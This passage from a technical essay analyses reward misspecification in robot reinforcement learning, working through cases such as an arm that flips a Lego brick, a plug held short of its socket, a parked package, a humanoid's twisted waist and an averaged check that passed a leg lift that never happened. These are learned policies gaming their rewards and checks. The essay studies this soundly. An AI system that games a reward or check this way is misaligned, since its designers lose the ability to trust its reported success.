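It also gives irreversible mistakes no greater penalty than standing still. If the box lands beyond the wall but off target, the robot can't reach it to correct the error, and the return is −60, the same as if the robot had never moved. Even a throw with a 10 percent chance of success has an expected return of −55, so trying it is better than standing still. With an extra penalty of 17 for losing the box beyond the wall, the careful throw in the example would have a higher expected return than the 70 percent one.

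The reward sometimes favours a slower approach. If a quick launch has a 40 percent chance of success and a careful one has 90 percent, for example, the careful launch has the higher return, −33 against −40. Vargas and colleagues observed something similar: where a single action was unlikely to succeed, the best results came from repositioning the box first, though this took longer. The robot also tried again after a miss if the box was still within reach. They call this persistence and compare it to human behaviour, but they also attribute it to the reward, which is the simpler explanation. The robot loses another point for every further step the box is off target, so it gains by trying again while it can still reach the box.

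### When the same motion would be a violation

Suppose the robot punches a box of wine glasses over the wall, and the box lands on target at step 10, for a return of −10. The return would also be −10 if the box held paperbacks, if somebody's hand were resting on the table near the target, or if the instruction had been to pick the box up and set it down. The reward depends only on the distance from the box to the target, so it is the same at every step in all these cases.

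Likewise, in the reward design problem, the instruction affects only how someone scores the finished policy. If two designers use the same simulator and reward but want different things, they will get the same policy, apart from randomness in training. One may be right to call it creative and the other right to call it dangerous.

The versions need different repairs, though. For the wine glasses, the designer could penalise sudden changes in the box's speed, which the simulator already reports. For the hand on the table, no reward can account for a person until the designer adds people to the simulation, because none of the 25 numbers depends on whether a person is there. Dharna and colleagues similarly distinguish flawed rewards, which need replacing, from environments with too few constraints, which need changing. They add that the boundary is fuzzy because the reward and the environment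 together specify the task.

An instruction to set the box down is even harder to follow. If the target is out of reach, the arm can obey only by leaving the box alone, which earns −60, the lowest possible return. The humanoid had a gentle alternative to throwing, but in the wall and ditch tasks, any successful policy has to launch the box.

### Throwing as the intended skill

Sometimes people do want a robot to throw. Kasaei, Voncina and Kasaei (2026), in *Learning to Throw Objects Safely in Multi-Obstacle Environments*, trained a two-armed robot to throw objects into a basket that one arm can't reach. It could pass the object to its other arm, but that is slow, and speed matters in a warehouse. The robot should avoid hitting the obstacles around the workspace, of which there are up to five.

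A person first guided the arm through a throw by hand. The policy adjusts only four numbers in that motion: where the shoulder joint starts and ends, when the gripper opens, and how long the throw takes. Punching is therefore impossible, whatever the reward. After each throw, the system checks whether an obstacle has moved. If so, the reward is 0, even if the object is in the basket. Otherwise a throw into the basket earns 1, and a miss earns

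$$r = 0.9\,e^{-100d^2} + 0.1\,e^{-2d^2} - \left(1 - e^{-10k^2}\right)$$

where $d$ is the object's final distance from the basket and $k$ is how much further away it ended up than it started ($k = 0$ if it came closer). With distances in metres, some results are:

| Outcome of the throw | Reward |
|---|---:|
| In the basket, no obstacle moved | 1 |
| Misses by 0.2 m, no obstacle moved | 0.11 |
| Misses by 0.5 m, no obstacle moved | 0.06 |
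| In the basket, but an obstacle moved | 0 |
| Lands 1.5 m away, having started 1 m away, no obstacle moved | −0.92 |

A clean miss by half a metre gets a higher reward than a successful throw that knocks something over. This puts part of the intent into the reward. It works like the gate on hand contact in the package task, except that it either leaves the reward unchanged or sets it to zero. The last row shows a weakness of such gates. If a throw is going badly wrong, hitting an obstacle raises the reward from −0.92 to 0, because the gate lowers the reward only when it would otherwise be positive. This probably does little harm here, since a policy that starts from a demonstrated throw should rarely send the object backwards. A designer could avoid the problem by giving a collision a lower reward than any miss.

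Kasaei and colleagues report success rates of up to 90 percent on a real robot in cluttered scenes. They define the success rate as the share of attempts in which the object lands in the basket, without mentioning obstacles. The 90 percent is therefore good evidence that the robot can throw accurately among obstacles, but it doesn't directly show how often the robot left them untouched. The reward also has no term for how hard the object lands, though this hardly matters for the milk box, banana, coke can and sneaker they tested.

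In *Curious Exploration via Structured World Models Yields Zero-Shot Object Manipulation*, Sancaktar, Blaes and Martius (2022) let a simulated arm play with blocks without any task, learned a model of how the blocks move, and then used the model to plan for particular rewards. In one task the arm had to throw blocks onto sites beyond its reach, and in another the blocks had to stay put. The throwing reward uses only the blocks' horizontal position. They warn that if the reward is only for moving a block closer to the site, the robot can push the block out of the arm's reach without getting it to the site. They therefore made reaching the site the main part of the reward and gave the term for getting closer a weight of only 0.001.

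Another task was to flip a block by 90 degrees. Its reward included a small term for keeping the gripper near its starting position, added because it helped the robot flip blocks in place instead of flicking them from the side. The term discourages flicking without measuring it, which is simple and apparently good enough. Flicking blocks sideways was unwanted here, although the other task required the arm to send blocks away.

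### Policies that push where they learned to grasp

A robot can also start with the intended method and then abandon it. In *SimpleVLA-RL*, Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026) trained a vision-language-action model, a network that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs arm movements. They first trained it to imitate 1,000 simulated demonstrations per task, then used reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for completing the task and 0 for failing.

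In one task, the robot has to move a can next to a pot. In every demonstration, it grasps the can, moves it and puts it down. After reinforcement learning, the robot pushed the can into place without grasping it. Li and colleagues saw the same change in tasks that involve placing one object beside another. They call it "pushcut", short for "push-driven shortcut", and present it as evidence that reinforcement learning can find strategies that imitation can't. They also note that grasping and pushing earn the same reward.

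A success here is worth 1 however long it takes, so the calculation for the wall doesn't apply, and what matters is how often each method works within the time limit. On the can task, the policy succeeded in 28.1 percent of trials after imitation and 61.2 percent after reinforcement learning. If an arm is bad at grasping, pushing may well succeed more often. Because training makes whatever succeeded more likely, successful attempts will then include more and more pushes. Li and colleagues also encouraged departures from the demonstrations by making the policy's choice of actions more random during training and removing a common penalty for straying from a reference policy.

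Whether the robot disobeyed depends on which version of the instructions is used. Both tasks come from *RoboTwin 2.0* (2025), a benchmark for two-armed robots that generates many wordings of each instruction. Its examples for putting one object to the left of another use verbs such as "set", "move" and "place", and none mentions grasping. The prompt used to generate these wordings lists "slide" as a suitable verb. But the benchmark also has longer task descriptions, which Baidu's quick-start guide, *Robotwin 2.0 快速实践*, reproduces and credits to the official documentation. The description of the left-of task calls for grasping the object, and the one for the can says to "pick up the can". These descriptions mention programming functions, so they were probably meant for whoever writes the demonstration program, not for the trained policy.

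The wording that the policy most likely received for the left-of task allowed pushing, but the description behind the demonstrations did not. Hardly anyone would mind if the arm pushed a closed can across a clear table. Pushing a full cup could spill it, yet a reward for success alone would still be 1 as long as the cup ended up in the right place.

### Ingenious or unwanted

Krakovna and colleagues, writing for DeepMind, put unexpected solutions on a spectrum. At one end is Move 37, played by the Go program AlphaGo against Lee Sedol, which surprised human experts and turned out to be pivotal. At the other is a robot arm that flips a Lego brick instead of stacking it. They write that there is no objective way to tell the two kinds apart. They also note that a loophole is a good sign for somebody who is only testing a learning algorithm, because the algorithm has found a new way to earn the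 reward. Vargas and colleagues were in roughly that position, since they wanted to see what the arm would come up with and nobody needed the box.

"No objective way" is too strong once somebody has said what they want, though it seems right if one may look only at the arm and the box. Whether the glasses broke and whether the gripper closed on the can are plain facts. Krakovna and colleagues' own diagram orders solutions by how correct the task specification was, and a specification can only be correct relative to an intent. Move 37 is an easy case because the rules of Go define winning, and winning was nearly everything anyone wanted from AlphaGo. Placing a box within 5 cm of its target is a much smaller part of what people want from a robot that handles boxes.

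Novelty can't replace intent as the test of whether a robot's solution is acceptable, since flipping the brick was novel too. Vargas and colleagues' definition of creativity adds "a given goal", but flipping the brick reaches the goal only if the goal is the reward formula rather than a stack. Harm is a better test. Almost nobody wants a robot to injure people or break things, so a designer can rule these out without knowing much about the task. But a demolition robot is supposed to break things, and ruling out harm doesn't settle whether a robot should push or lift an unbreakable can.

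Designers often haven't fully decided what they want. Vargas and colleagues presumably had no view about punching until they saw the robot do it, and then they liked it. Sancaktar and colleagues disliked the flicks and wrote a term to penalize them. Such reactions are evidence of what designers want, though people who have just watched their robot succeed may judge it generously. An instruction written before training is a better standard. It settles the case of the thrown package, but not the case of the pushed objects, because RoboTwin's designers wrote two versions of the task and only one requires a grasp.

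## Rewards for being close: a flipped brick, a hovering plug and a parked package

The arm that flipped a Lego brick was collecting a reward meant for an intermediate step. Its designers had to reward partial progress because the arm learned nothing from a reward for the finished stack alone. A robot can end up pursuing these intermediate rewards instead of the finished task, especially when it can collect them again at every step.

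### The brick

Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017), in *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, wanted a simulated arm to pick up one Lego Duplo brick and stack it on another. Each episode lasted 150 steps, or 7.5 seconds. The simplest of their staged rewards pays, at every step,

$$r = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the bricks are stacked} \\ 0.25 & \text{if not, but the first brick is more than 3 cm above the table} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

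The 3 cm condition stands in for a grasp. Popov and colleagues reasoned that the brick could be that high only if the arm was holding it, but that inference depends on which point of the brick the program measures. In one attempt, the arm flipped the brick over because the program calculated the grasping reward from "the wrong reference point on the brick". Krakovna and colleagues identify that point as the bottom face, which is on top when the brick lies upside down.

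Krakovna and colleagues describe the arm as rewarded for the height of the bottom face, which suggests that more height earned more reward. The published formulas give a fixed 0.25 above the threshold, however high the brick is lifted. Popov and colleagues did not print the faulty version, but if it had the same form, a flip earned as much as a proper lift.

The flip was probably not the best policy even under the faulty reward. With the printed weights and no discounting, an arm that flips the brick at step 10 collects 0.25 for 140 steps, or 35. An arm that stacks the bricks at step 50 collects 100, plus any reward it earned before then. The flip therefore resembles Jueng's pit with a reward of +5, which trapped the agent although the goal was worth more. A better learner might have learned to stack the bricks even with the faulty reward.

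In another failure, the arm held the brick instead of stacking it, because stacking meant losing the grasping reward before receiving the stacking reward. If 100 steps remain, holding the brick earns 25. An attempt that succeeds after five steps without reward earns 95, and one that drops the brick and never recovers it earns 0, so attempting to stack is worthwhile only if it succeeds more than 26 percent of the time. Early in training, the arm succeeds less often than that, so it keeps holding the brick and doesn't get the practice it needs to improve.

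Popov and colleagues found two fixes. The first was to let the reward keep rising as the held brick approached the other brick. (Their printed formula uses the brick's distance from the fingers instead, presumably a typo, since the definition just above it is correct.) The second was to start episodes at random points along the successful attempts of a controller that could already stack. Some episodes then began with the task nearly done, and the arm learned from the stacking reward alone within a million steps. This removes the need to reward partial progress, but it requires a person or system that can already do the task.

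### The plug

Nine years later, Lee and colleagues reported a similar failure in the charger task. The robot arm has to bring the charger to within 5 mm of its fully inserted position, at nearly the right angle. In the recorded episode, the gripper has the charger by step 8, holds it in front of the socket by step 14, and stays there until the episode ends at step 200. The closeness term is 0.71 at step 14 and never rises above about 0.72. The Reward Design Agent uses GPT-5 to review recordings, and its assessment was that the closeness terms had levelled off and gave the robot little incentive to push.

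The reward code printed with this example shows how small the gain from pushing can be. Its position term is $2e^{-d/0.05}$, where $d$ is the distance in metres from the inserted position. Moving from 1 cm to 5 mm raises it from 1.64 to 1.81. The terms for approaching, gripping and aligning add up to as much as 4.8, so a robot hovering 1 cm away can earn about 6.4 per step. Success adds 8. (The recording probably comes from another candidate reward, since its terms have different names and its bonus is 10.)

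Whether hovering is the best policy under this code depends on whether success ends the episode, which the printed task code does not specify. If it does, inserting the plug earns at most 14.8, once, while hovering is worth about $6.4 / (1 - 0.95) = 128$ with the discount factor of 0.95 that Lee and colleagues used for this task. If the episode continues, an inserted plug earns up to 14.8 at every step, and a robot that hovers has failed to learn the better policy. GPT-5's instructions specified a "one-time terminal reward", which is consistent with success ending the episode.

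GPT-5's repair is hard to assess because its notes and its code don't match. According to the notes, the robot was aligning the charger too far from the socket, but the recording shows the charger right in front of it. The code adds a term that rises steeply over the last centimetre. Between 1 cm and 5 mm, this term increases by 0.48, nearly three times as much as the old one. However, it also gives 1.1 per step for stopping at 6 mm, so if success ends the episode, it makes hovering even more rewarding. After all five rounds, the system's policies plugged in the charger 67 percent of the time, while neither Eureka's reward nor the benchmark's own ever produced a success. It is unclear which change got the robot past hovering.

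### The package

In the recording of the humanoid that shoved the package with its torso, the package slows as it nears the target and then stops. From step 312 to step 499 the closeness term stays at about 0.92, and the success signal is 0 throughout. If the recorded term is unweighted and follows the formula in the printed reward code, the package started 2.35 m from the target and stopped 0.24 m away. That starting distance is within the task's range, but the final distance is more than the 0.1 m allowed for success.

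The following calculation applies the printed code to a parked box. It is an inference from the code, which Lee and colleagues do not draw. Success pays 8 once and ends the episode. A robot that leaves the box short of the target and collects $v$ at every step has a return, with the discount factor of 0.98, of

$$v + 0.98\,v + 0.98^2\,v + \dots = \frac{v}{1 - 0.98} = 50v$$

Waiting is therefore worth more than finishing once $v$ exceeds $8/50 = 0.16$. Just outside the 0.1 m limit, the reward at each step includes 0.14 for closeness, 0.05 for having stopped near the target and 0.05 because the box isn't turning. These terms alone total 0.24, so waiting is worth 12 and finishing 8. At 0.24 m from the target, they still total 0.21. A robot that also stands upright behind the box receives roughly 0.6 per step, which makes waiting worth 30.

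It would earn more reward if the standing-height term worked. That term compares the height of the robot's pelvis with 1.65 m, but the pelvis of a standing robot this size is only about 1 m high, so the term adds almost no reward. As with the brick, the program measures from the wrong point.

The 500-step limit does little to change this. At 0.24 per step, waiting until the end is worth more than finishing at once if at least 55 steps remain. The best plan is to wait and deliver the box on the last step, but at step 312, with 188 steps left, the bonus for doing so is worth only 0.18, so the robot has little to gain from learning that final push.

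A bonus above 12, or above 30 for the upright robot, would make finishing the better choice. Raising the discount factor helped a careful push compete with a throw, but here it strengthens the incentive to park. At 0.999, waiting through the last 188 steps at 0.24 per step is worth 41, so the bonus would have to exceed 41.

None of this proves why the robot in the recording stopped. Its logged terms don't match the printed code either, and a robot crouching against a box may have lacked the control to move it another 15 cm. The policies the system selected did deliver the package. Even when a reward favours parking, the robot may not learn to park, because a box with some momentum can slide into the target area and end the episode before the robot has learned to wait.

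Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) warn in *When LLM Reward Design Fails* that bonuses given at every step can encourage an agent to delay the end of an episode. Giving a bonus only once per episode stops it from accumulating, although it can still change which route the agent prefers. They also use a simple alarm, mostly on grid-world puzzles. If the average shaped reward is above 0.5 and the success rate is below 20 percent, the reward may be encouraging something other than the task. This kind of check suits the hovering plug and the parked package, which earn steady reward without succeeding, but it would miss the thrown package, which passed the success test. Wang and colleagues call the rule a heuristic, and it raised false alarms on some tasks.

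### Paying for changes in closeness

Rewarding a robot for progress is safer if it is also penalised for losing progress. In 1998 Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm rewarded a learning agent for riding a bicycle towards a goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres, as recounted in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016).

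Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which extra rewards are safe. Their answer is the form that removed the football-playing agent's loop earlier, in which the score $\Phi$ is called the potential. Added to the original reward $R$ for moving from $s$ to $s'$ by action $a$, it gives

$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

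They proved that $R'$ and $R$ have the same optimal policies. They also proved that this form is necessary, apart from rescaling the reward, because any other added reward may make a worse policy optimal unless the designer knows more about the environment.

The proof comes down to cancellation. Over an episode that visits $s_0, s_1, s_2, \dots$, the extra rewards add up to

$$\big[\gamma\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)\big] + \gamma\big[\gamma\Phi(s_2) - \Phi(s_1)\big] + \dots = -\Phi(s_0)$$

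Each potential after the first appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these terms cancel. The remaining term depends only on the episode's starting state, so it is the same for every policy.

A package world with three states shows the effect on parking. The box is far from the target, near it, or delivered, and delivery pays 8 and ends the episode. One version of the reward adds 0.24 for every step that leaves the box near the target. The other uses potentials of 0 for far, 4 for near and 0 for delivered. Moving the box near then pays $0.98 \times 4 = 3.92$, leaving it there costs 0.08 per step, taking it away again costs 4, and delivering it pays $8 - 4 = 4$. Starting from far, with $\gamma = 0.98$, the returns are:

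| Plan | Delivery bonus only | Plus 0.24 per step near | Plus potential |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Move near, then deliver | 7.84 | 8.08 | 7.84 |
| Move near, wait 100 steps, deliver | 1.04 | 11.48 | 1.04 |
| Move near and stay for ever | 0 | 12.00 | 0 |
| Go back and forth for ever | 0 | 6.06 | 0 |

The reward for being near the destination makes parking the best plan. Potential-based shaping leaves every plan with exactly the return it had without shaping, but the robot still gets 3.92 as soon as it moves the box near the destination, long before its first delivery.

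*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* points out that the cancellation requires a potential of zero wherever an episode ends. Suppose the robot falls over beside the nearby box, which ends the episode, and the program leaves the potential at 4. The robot then gets a return of 3.84 for moving the box near and falling over, although it accomplished nothing. If the potential is zero when the robot falls, the return is 0. *Event2Reward* (2026) follows this rule and uses a neural network's estimate of how much of a task is complete as the potential.

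*Robo-Dopamine* (Tan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) also trained a model to estimate progress from 0 to 1, and considered using the plain difference $\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ as the reward. This omits only the factor $\gamma$ from the potential-based formula, but the paper shows that maximising it is equivalent to maximising the discounted sum of progress over all later steps, which rewards staying in a fairly good state. Suppose a robot holds a plug at progress 0.9, and a push will either insert it or drop it permanently. If the plain difference is the only reward, the push gains 0.1 or loses 0.9, so it is worthwhile only if it succeeds more than 90 percent of the time. With the potential-based form and a reward of 1 for completion, holding still for ever returns no more than dropping the plug, so any chance of success justifies the push.

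Tan and colleagues tested this on three tasks with real robots. The full system succeeded in 85.0 percent of trials on average, compared with 41.3 percent without potential-based shaping. They report that without shaping, the robots reached states that were good enough and stayed there. If that version also lacked the completion reward, this would explain part of the drop, but the behaviour matches the calculation.

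The theorem describes the best policy but doesn't guarantee that a robot will find it. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* proved that, for several learning algorithms, the potential has the same effect as initial guesses about each action's value. Good guesses speed up learning, but poor ones can mislead the robot for a while. *Beyond Pixels* (2026) warns that flat stretches in the potential can still trap exploration in long manipulation tasks. If the potential levelled off a centimetre from the socket, the robot would no longer gain reward by hovering there, but it would also get no signal to push the plug in.

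### What the original reward leaves out

Potential-based shaping keeps the original reward's faults as well as its merits. If the only original reward for the package is the success bonus, the throw in the earlier illustration returns 2.38 and the careful push 0.14. Adding a potential subtracts the same number from both, so the throw remains the better choice, as the theorem guarantees.

The Lego task's final test has this kind of gap. Popov and colleagues' formula counts the bricks as stacked when the centre of the first is close enough to a point just above the second. It doesn't check whether the first brick is the right way up or whether the arm has let go. An arm that held the brick in exactly that spot would earn 1 per step, with or without a potential. In Tan and colleagues' system, the completion reward itself comes from the progress model, and a task counts as finished when the model's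 estimate reaches 0.95. Shaping doesn't correct the error if that estimate is wrong.

A designer also has to decide which terms are hints and which are part of the intent. Closeness to the target is a hint, because a nearly delivered package has no value in itself. An upright posture and both hands on the box are part of the intent, because they are in the instruction. If the designer puts them into the potential, the robot gains reward by straightening up and loses the same amount by slumping, so the best policy is the same as it would have been without them. To affect the best policy, they have to go into the original reward. This may be one reason for a pattern described in *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, that most successes of reinforcement learning in robotics have relied on direct shaping without the guarantee.

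But terms for posture and contact can also reward parking. In the printed package reward, an upright torso earns up to 0.15 per step and hand contact another 0.15. Even if the designer moved every term for closeness into a potential, a robot standing correctly behind a parked box could collect 0.30 per step, which is worth 15, still well above the 8 for finishing. The designer could penalize bad posture instead of rewarding good posture, so that perfect waiting earns 0. A robot that hasn't yet learned to stand well would then be penalized at every step, and it could stop the penalties by falling over, because a fall ends the episode.

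## A walking humanoid that scores well with its waist at the limit

The posture terms that can favor parking are also necessary. If a reward has no term for a joint, anything else in the reward that depends even slightly on that joint determines where it ends up. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (Bora, 2026) describes a simulated humanoid whose logged statistics all improved while its waist was twisted to its limit.

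Bora, an independent researcher and the paper's only author, trained the robot on a single laptop. The robot is 1.91 m tall and weighs 69 kg. Its policy controls eleven joints: five in each leg and one at the waist that turns the upper body left or right. Training took 13,500 iterations in four stages, each continuing from the previous stage's policy. All the results come from simulation and one line of training with one random seed, so they are good evidence that these failures can happen, but not of how often they do.

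### Why walking rewards have so many terms

An instruction to walk forward at 1 m/s specifies almost nothing about how a robot should hold or move its body. The robot could follow it while stooping, crossing its feet or hopping, so designers add reward terms to rule out these behaviors. *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes* (Seo, Sferrazza et al., 2025) reports that humanoid rewards have often had more than 20 terms, which makes them hard to tune.

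Seo and colleagues got two real humanoids to walk with fewer than ten reward terms. The terms cover commanded speed and turning rate, swing-foot height, foot placement, an upright torso, smooth control and not falling. Another term penalizes straying from a default pose, which discourages extreme positions in any joint. A short reward can work if it includes a general term like this to cover the joints that nobody thought about individually.

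### The waist

Designers often borrow reward terms from other projects. In *Agent-Driven Autonomous Reinforcement Learning Research* (2026), an AI agent training a four-legged robot took terms from openly available code and tuned them. Bora's waist penalty came from the configuration of a robot that turns with joints in its hips. Bora's robot lacks those joints, so the penalty presumably looked like a hindrance, and Bora removed it for training on rough terrain. The waist then sat at its 45-degree limit on every step.

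A small incentive is enough to cause this. Let $q$ be the waist angle and $g(q)$ the effect of that angle on the rest of the return. If $g$ rises steadily with $q$, however gently, the best angle is the largest one the joint allows. Suppose that twisting gains 0.1 per radian. The robot then turns its waist to 45 degrees, or 0.785 radians, for a gain of just 0.08. With a penalty of $\mu q^2$, the best angle is instead where the slope of the gain equals the slope of the penalty:

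$$0.1 = 2\mu q \quad\Rightarrow\quad q = \frac{0.1}{2\mu}$$

For $\mu = 0.5$, that is 0.1 radians, or about 6 degrees. Bora doesn't identify what the real robot gained by twisting.

The twisted policy had a reward of 27.4 and fell in 2.8 percent of episodes, while the corrected policy had a reward of 25.7 and fell in 5.3 percent. The difference in reward means little, because the two policies trained on different reward functions and a waist penalty by itself lowers the total. The difference in falls is more troubling, because a designer choosing by fall rate would have kept the twisted policy. That difference may be due to chance. It may also be due to terrain, since training made the ground harder as the robot improved, and Bora doesn't say whether the two policies faced equally difficult ground. Either way, the problem with the waist wasn't visible in the logged statistics.

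Bora's final repair gives the policy a target waist angle $q^*$ of up to 40 degrees either way, which is zero half the time. The reward for tracking it is $e^{-(q-q^*)^2/0.2^2}$, where $q$ is the actual waist angle. In the four stages, the average error at the end of training was between 3 and 4 degrees. *HERO* (2026), a system for grasping objects with a humanoid, uses a reward of the same form for the waist. *Learning Versatile Humanoid Manipulation with Touch Dreaming* (2026) uses a penalty instead, and weights the waist ten times as heavily as most of the leg joints. Bora recommends that every joint the policy controls have a target or a penalty, as well as a term that keeps it away from its limits.

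### Creeping forward on a command to stand still

A joint can also have a term that is too weak in the wrong place. Bora's robot crept forward whenever its commanded speed was zero, although the reward had a term for matching the command. For a drift speed $v$, that term was

$$e^{-v^2/\sigma^2}$$

This is a bell curve with its peak at zero drift. Designers like it because it is smooth and stays between 0 and 1. With $\sigma = 0.5$ m/s, a robot drifting at 0.2 m/s still earns $e^{-0.04/0.25} = 0.85$, so it loses only 15 percent of the reward for standing still.

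The trouble is that the top of the curve is flat. Suppose drifting also has some advantage $g(v)$, for instance because stepping slightly forward is easier to balance than standing still. The total is $f(v) = e^{-v^2/\sigma^2} + g(v)$, and its slope is

$$f'(v) = -\frac{2v}{\sigma^2}\,e^{-v^2/\sigma^2} + g'(v)$$

At $v = 0$, the first part vanishes and the slope is $g'(0)$. If $g'(0)$ is positive, however small, some forward drift earns more reward than standing still. Near zero, the loss from the bell curve grows with the square of the speed, while the gain grows in proportion to the speed, so the gain is larger at small enough speeds.

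Bora repaired this by subtracting $\lambda|v|$, with $\lambda = 1.5$, whenever the command was zero. The absolute value has a sharp corner at zero, so even the slightest drift reduces the reward by $\lambda$ per m/s. Standing still then earns more reward than any small drift as long as $\lambda$ is greater than $g'(0)$. The table shows the effect for an invented advantage of 0.5 per m/s and an assumed bell curve weight of 1.

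| Drift (m/s) | Gain from drifting | Loss on the bell curve | Net, bell curve only | Net with the added cost |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.02 | 0.010 | 0.002 | +0.008 | −0.022 |
| 0.05 | 0.025 | 0.010 | +0.015 | −0.060 |
| 0.10 | 0.050 | 0.039 | +0.011 | −0.139 |
| 0.20 | 0.100 | 0.148 | −0.048 | −0.348 |

With the bell curve alone, the best policy in this example drifts at about 0.06 m/s. With the added cost, it stands still.

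After the repair, Bora measured a drift of 0.01 to 0.04 m/s. The paper doesn't report the earlier drift, so the size of the improvement is unknown. The theory predicts no drift, but a learned policy only approximates the best one.

A designer could instead make the bell curve narrower. With $\sigma = 0.1$, the best drift in the example shrinks to 0.0025 m/s, which hardly anyone would notice. But a robot that is off by 0.5 m/s would then receive $e^{-25}$, which is almost zero, and slowing down a little would barely raise it. The term would therefore give almost no guidance early in training, when the robot moves badly. The absolute-value penalty avoids this because its slope is the same at every speed.

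### A check that passed a leg lift without the lift

Bora also taught the robot to stand on one leg and lift the other. The robot earned reward for following a reference motion, which is a list of target angles for each joint over time. Training began with a small version of the motion and enlarged it in steps, a method called a curriculum. Each enlargement happened only if the tracking error, averaged over all the tracked joints and the whole motion, was below 0.25 radians (14 degrees). Researchers call this kind of check a gate too, but it doesn't multiply any reward as the gates in earlier sections do.

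The check passed every time, seven times in a row and about as fast as the schedule allowed. Yet the hip that was supposed to raise the leg missed its target by 59 degrees, or 1.03 radians. If one joint out of ten misses by that much for 30 percent of the motion, it adds very little to the average:

$$\frac{1.03 \times 0.3}{10} = 0.031 \text{ radians}$$

The logged average was 0.06 to 0.07 radians, far below the threshold. If the other nine joints were perfect, the hip could miss by 8.3 radians, more than a full turn, before the check failed, so no error the hip could physically make would have stopped the training from moving on.

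Requiring the robot not to fall didn't help, because a robot that keeps both feet on the floor is in no danger of falling. Bora proposes checking the largest error among the joints that the motion actually moves, much as GPT-5's gate on the package took the worse of the two hands. A second condition would require the lifted foot to carry less than 1 newton for part of the motion and reach a minimum height. Bora also suggests counting how often a check rejects an attempt, since passing a check that never rejects any is no evidence of the robot's skill.

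Averages hide similar faults in other humanoids. In *HumanTracker*, Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026) collected human judgements of simulated robots copying recorded human movements, and trained a model to predict those judgements as scores from 0 to 100. On movements involving interaction with objects or surroundings, a controller called TWIST2 had a lower average joint error than one called SONIC (0.111 against 0.128 radians), but scored only 28.3 against SONIC's 54.6. TWIST2 completed somewhat fewer of the movements (91 percent against 98), but that difference seems too small to explain the gap in scores. Liu and colleagues attribute the mismatch to averaging error over joints and time, which misses sliding feet, badly timed contacts and poor balance.

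### A motion the robot could not balance

The first leg-lift motions, which Bora wrote by hand, had a more basic fault. They kept every joint within its limits, but the lifted pose put the robot's centre of mass 0.21 m to the side of the foot it was standing on, so a robot holding that pose would topple over.

Bora tried seven changes to the reward, the starting conditions and the exploration. Each improved the quantity it targeted, but none got the robot to stand on one leg. Because falling carried a large penalty, the best policy was to keep both feet down and stay close to the reference angles. Extra reward terms can change which of the possible motions scores best, but they can't produce a motion the robot is unable to make.

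The fix was to roll the supporting leg sideways at the hip, with an opposite roll at the ankle to keep the sole flat. This moves the centre of mass by about 0.95 cm per degree, so covering 21 cm would take 22 degrees. Bora used 20 degrees, which leaves the centre of mass 2 cm short and stays within the joint's 27-degree limit.

Even then, a policy that had to discover this shift from the reward held the joint at 1 to 3 degrees instead of 20. Bora got the foot off the ground by adding the reference angles directly to the joint commands. With this change, a policy that outputs zero already performs the lift, and training only has to correct that motion. The seven failed changes are therefore weaker evidence than they first appear. The original motion was impossible to hold, but the robot also failed to learn a possible one from the reward alone, so some of the difficulty was in exploration.

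Bora's balance test also works only for slow movements. In ordinary walking, the centre of mass is often outside the supporting foot, and the next step catches the body. A reference for a kick or a jump could fail the test and still be feasible.

Araújo, Ze and colleagues (2025), in *Retargeting Matters*, are more optimistic about rewards. They studied the faults that can appear when human movements are converted to a robot's proportions, such as feet sliding or sinking into the floor. They hypothesise that enough work on the reward and on varying the simulated physics can mostly overcome these faults. When they held the reward fixed, policies could still follow most of the 21 movements they tested, but the faults made a few difficult or impossible to learn. The two views are compatible because small adjustments can correct a slightly sliding foot and leave the movement recognisable, but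 they can't correct a centre of mass 21 cm out of place. *OmniTrack* (2026) avoids the question by first having a policy perform each movement in the simulator and using the result, which obeys the simulated physics, as the reference.

### How much to blame the reward

Bora argues that the reward is only one of several stand-ins for what a designer cares about. A check on average error stands in for skill, a reference motion for an achievable movement, and a test statistic for robustness. Any of them can look fine when what it stands in for is missing.

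The test statistics were also misleading. During training, the lifted foot measured 61 to 69 percent of its target height. When Bora switched off the random variation that training adds to the policy's actions, the foot didn't lift at all. The variation had been tipping it onto its toe while it still carried about half the robot's weight. In another test, 88 percent of the robots fell after a sideways push of 0.5 m/s, but only 50 percent fell after a push of 2.0 m/s from the same side. All the simulated robots had started together, so each push caught them all at the same point in their stride. With the pushes at random times, 3 percent of walking robots fell at 0.5 m/s and 47 percent at 2.0 m/s. Adding more robots to the original push test would not have corrected its results, because they would all have been in step too.

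These cases are a good reason to check more than the reward when a robot misbehaves. Bora's further claim, that optimisation exploited the averaged check just as it exploits a reward, is hard to reconcile with the record. The check never rejected anything, so it can't have favoured the policy that kept both feet down. The reward and the fall penalty favoured that policy, and the check only concealed the missing lift. A stricter check would have exposed the problem but could not have trained the robot to lift its feet.

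The reference motion is harder to classify. It is part of the tracking reward's formula, so a policy that collects reward with both feet on the floor fits the definition of reward misspecification. But the useful fix was to change the target pose, and a designer who looked only at the reward terms and their weights would not have found it.

### Asking a language model for safety terms

A language model might remember reward terms that people forget. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2024) tested this in *DrEureka* with a Unitree Go1, a small four-legged robot that had to run forward at 2 m/s. They used Eureka to write the reward, once with only that task description and once with a safety instruction added. In the instruction, they told Eureka that the policy would run on a real robot and should be steady, with the torso level and 0.34 m above the ground, smooth leg movements, and joints away from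 their limits.

Without the instruction, GPT-4 wrote a sum of three terms: a reward for speed and penalties for abrupt actions and for rotation of the body. With it, GPT-4 wrote a product of five:

$$r = e^{-|v-2|}\; e^{-5|h-0.34|}\; e^{-5\,d}\; L\; e^{-0.1\,\Delta a}$$

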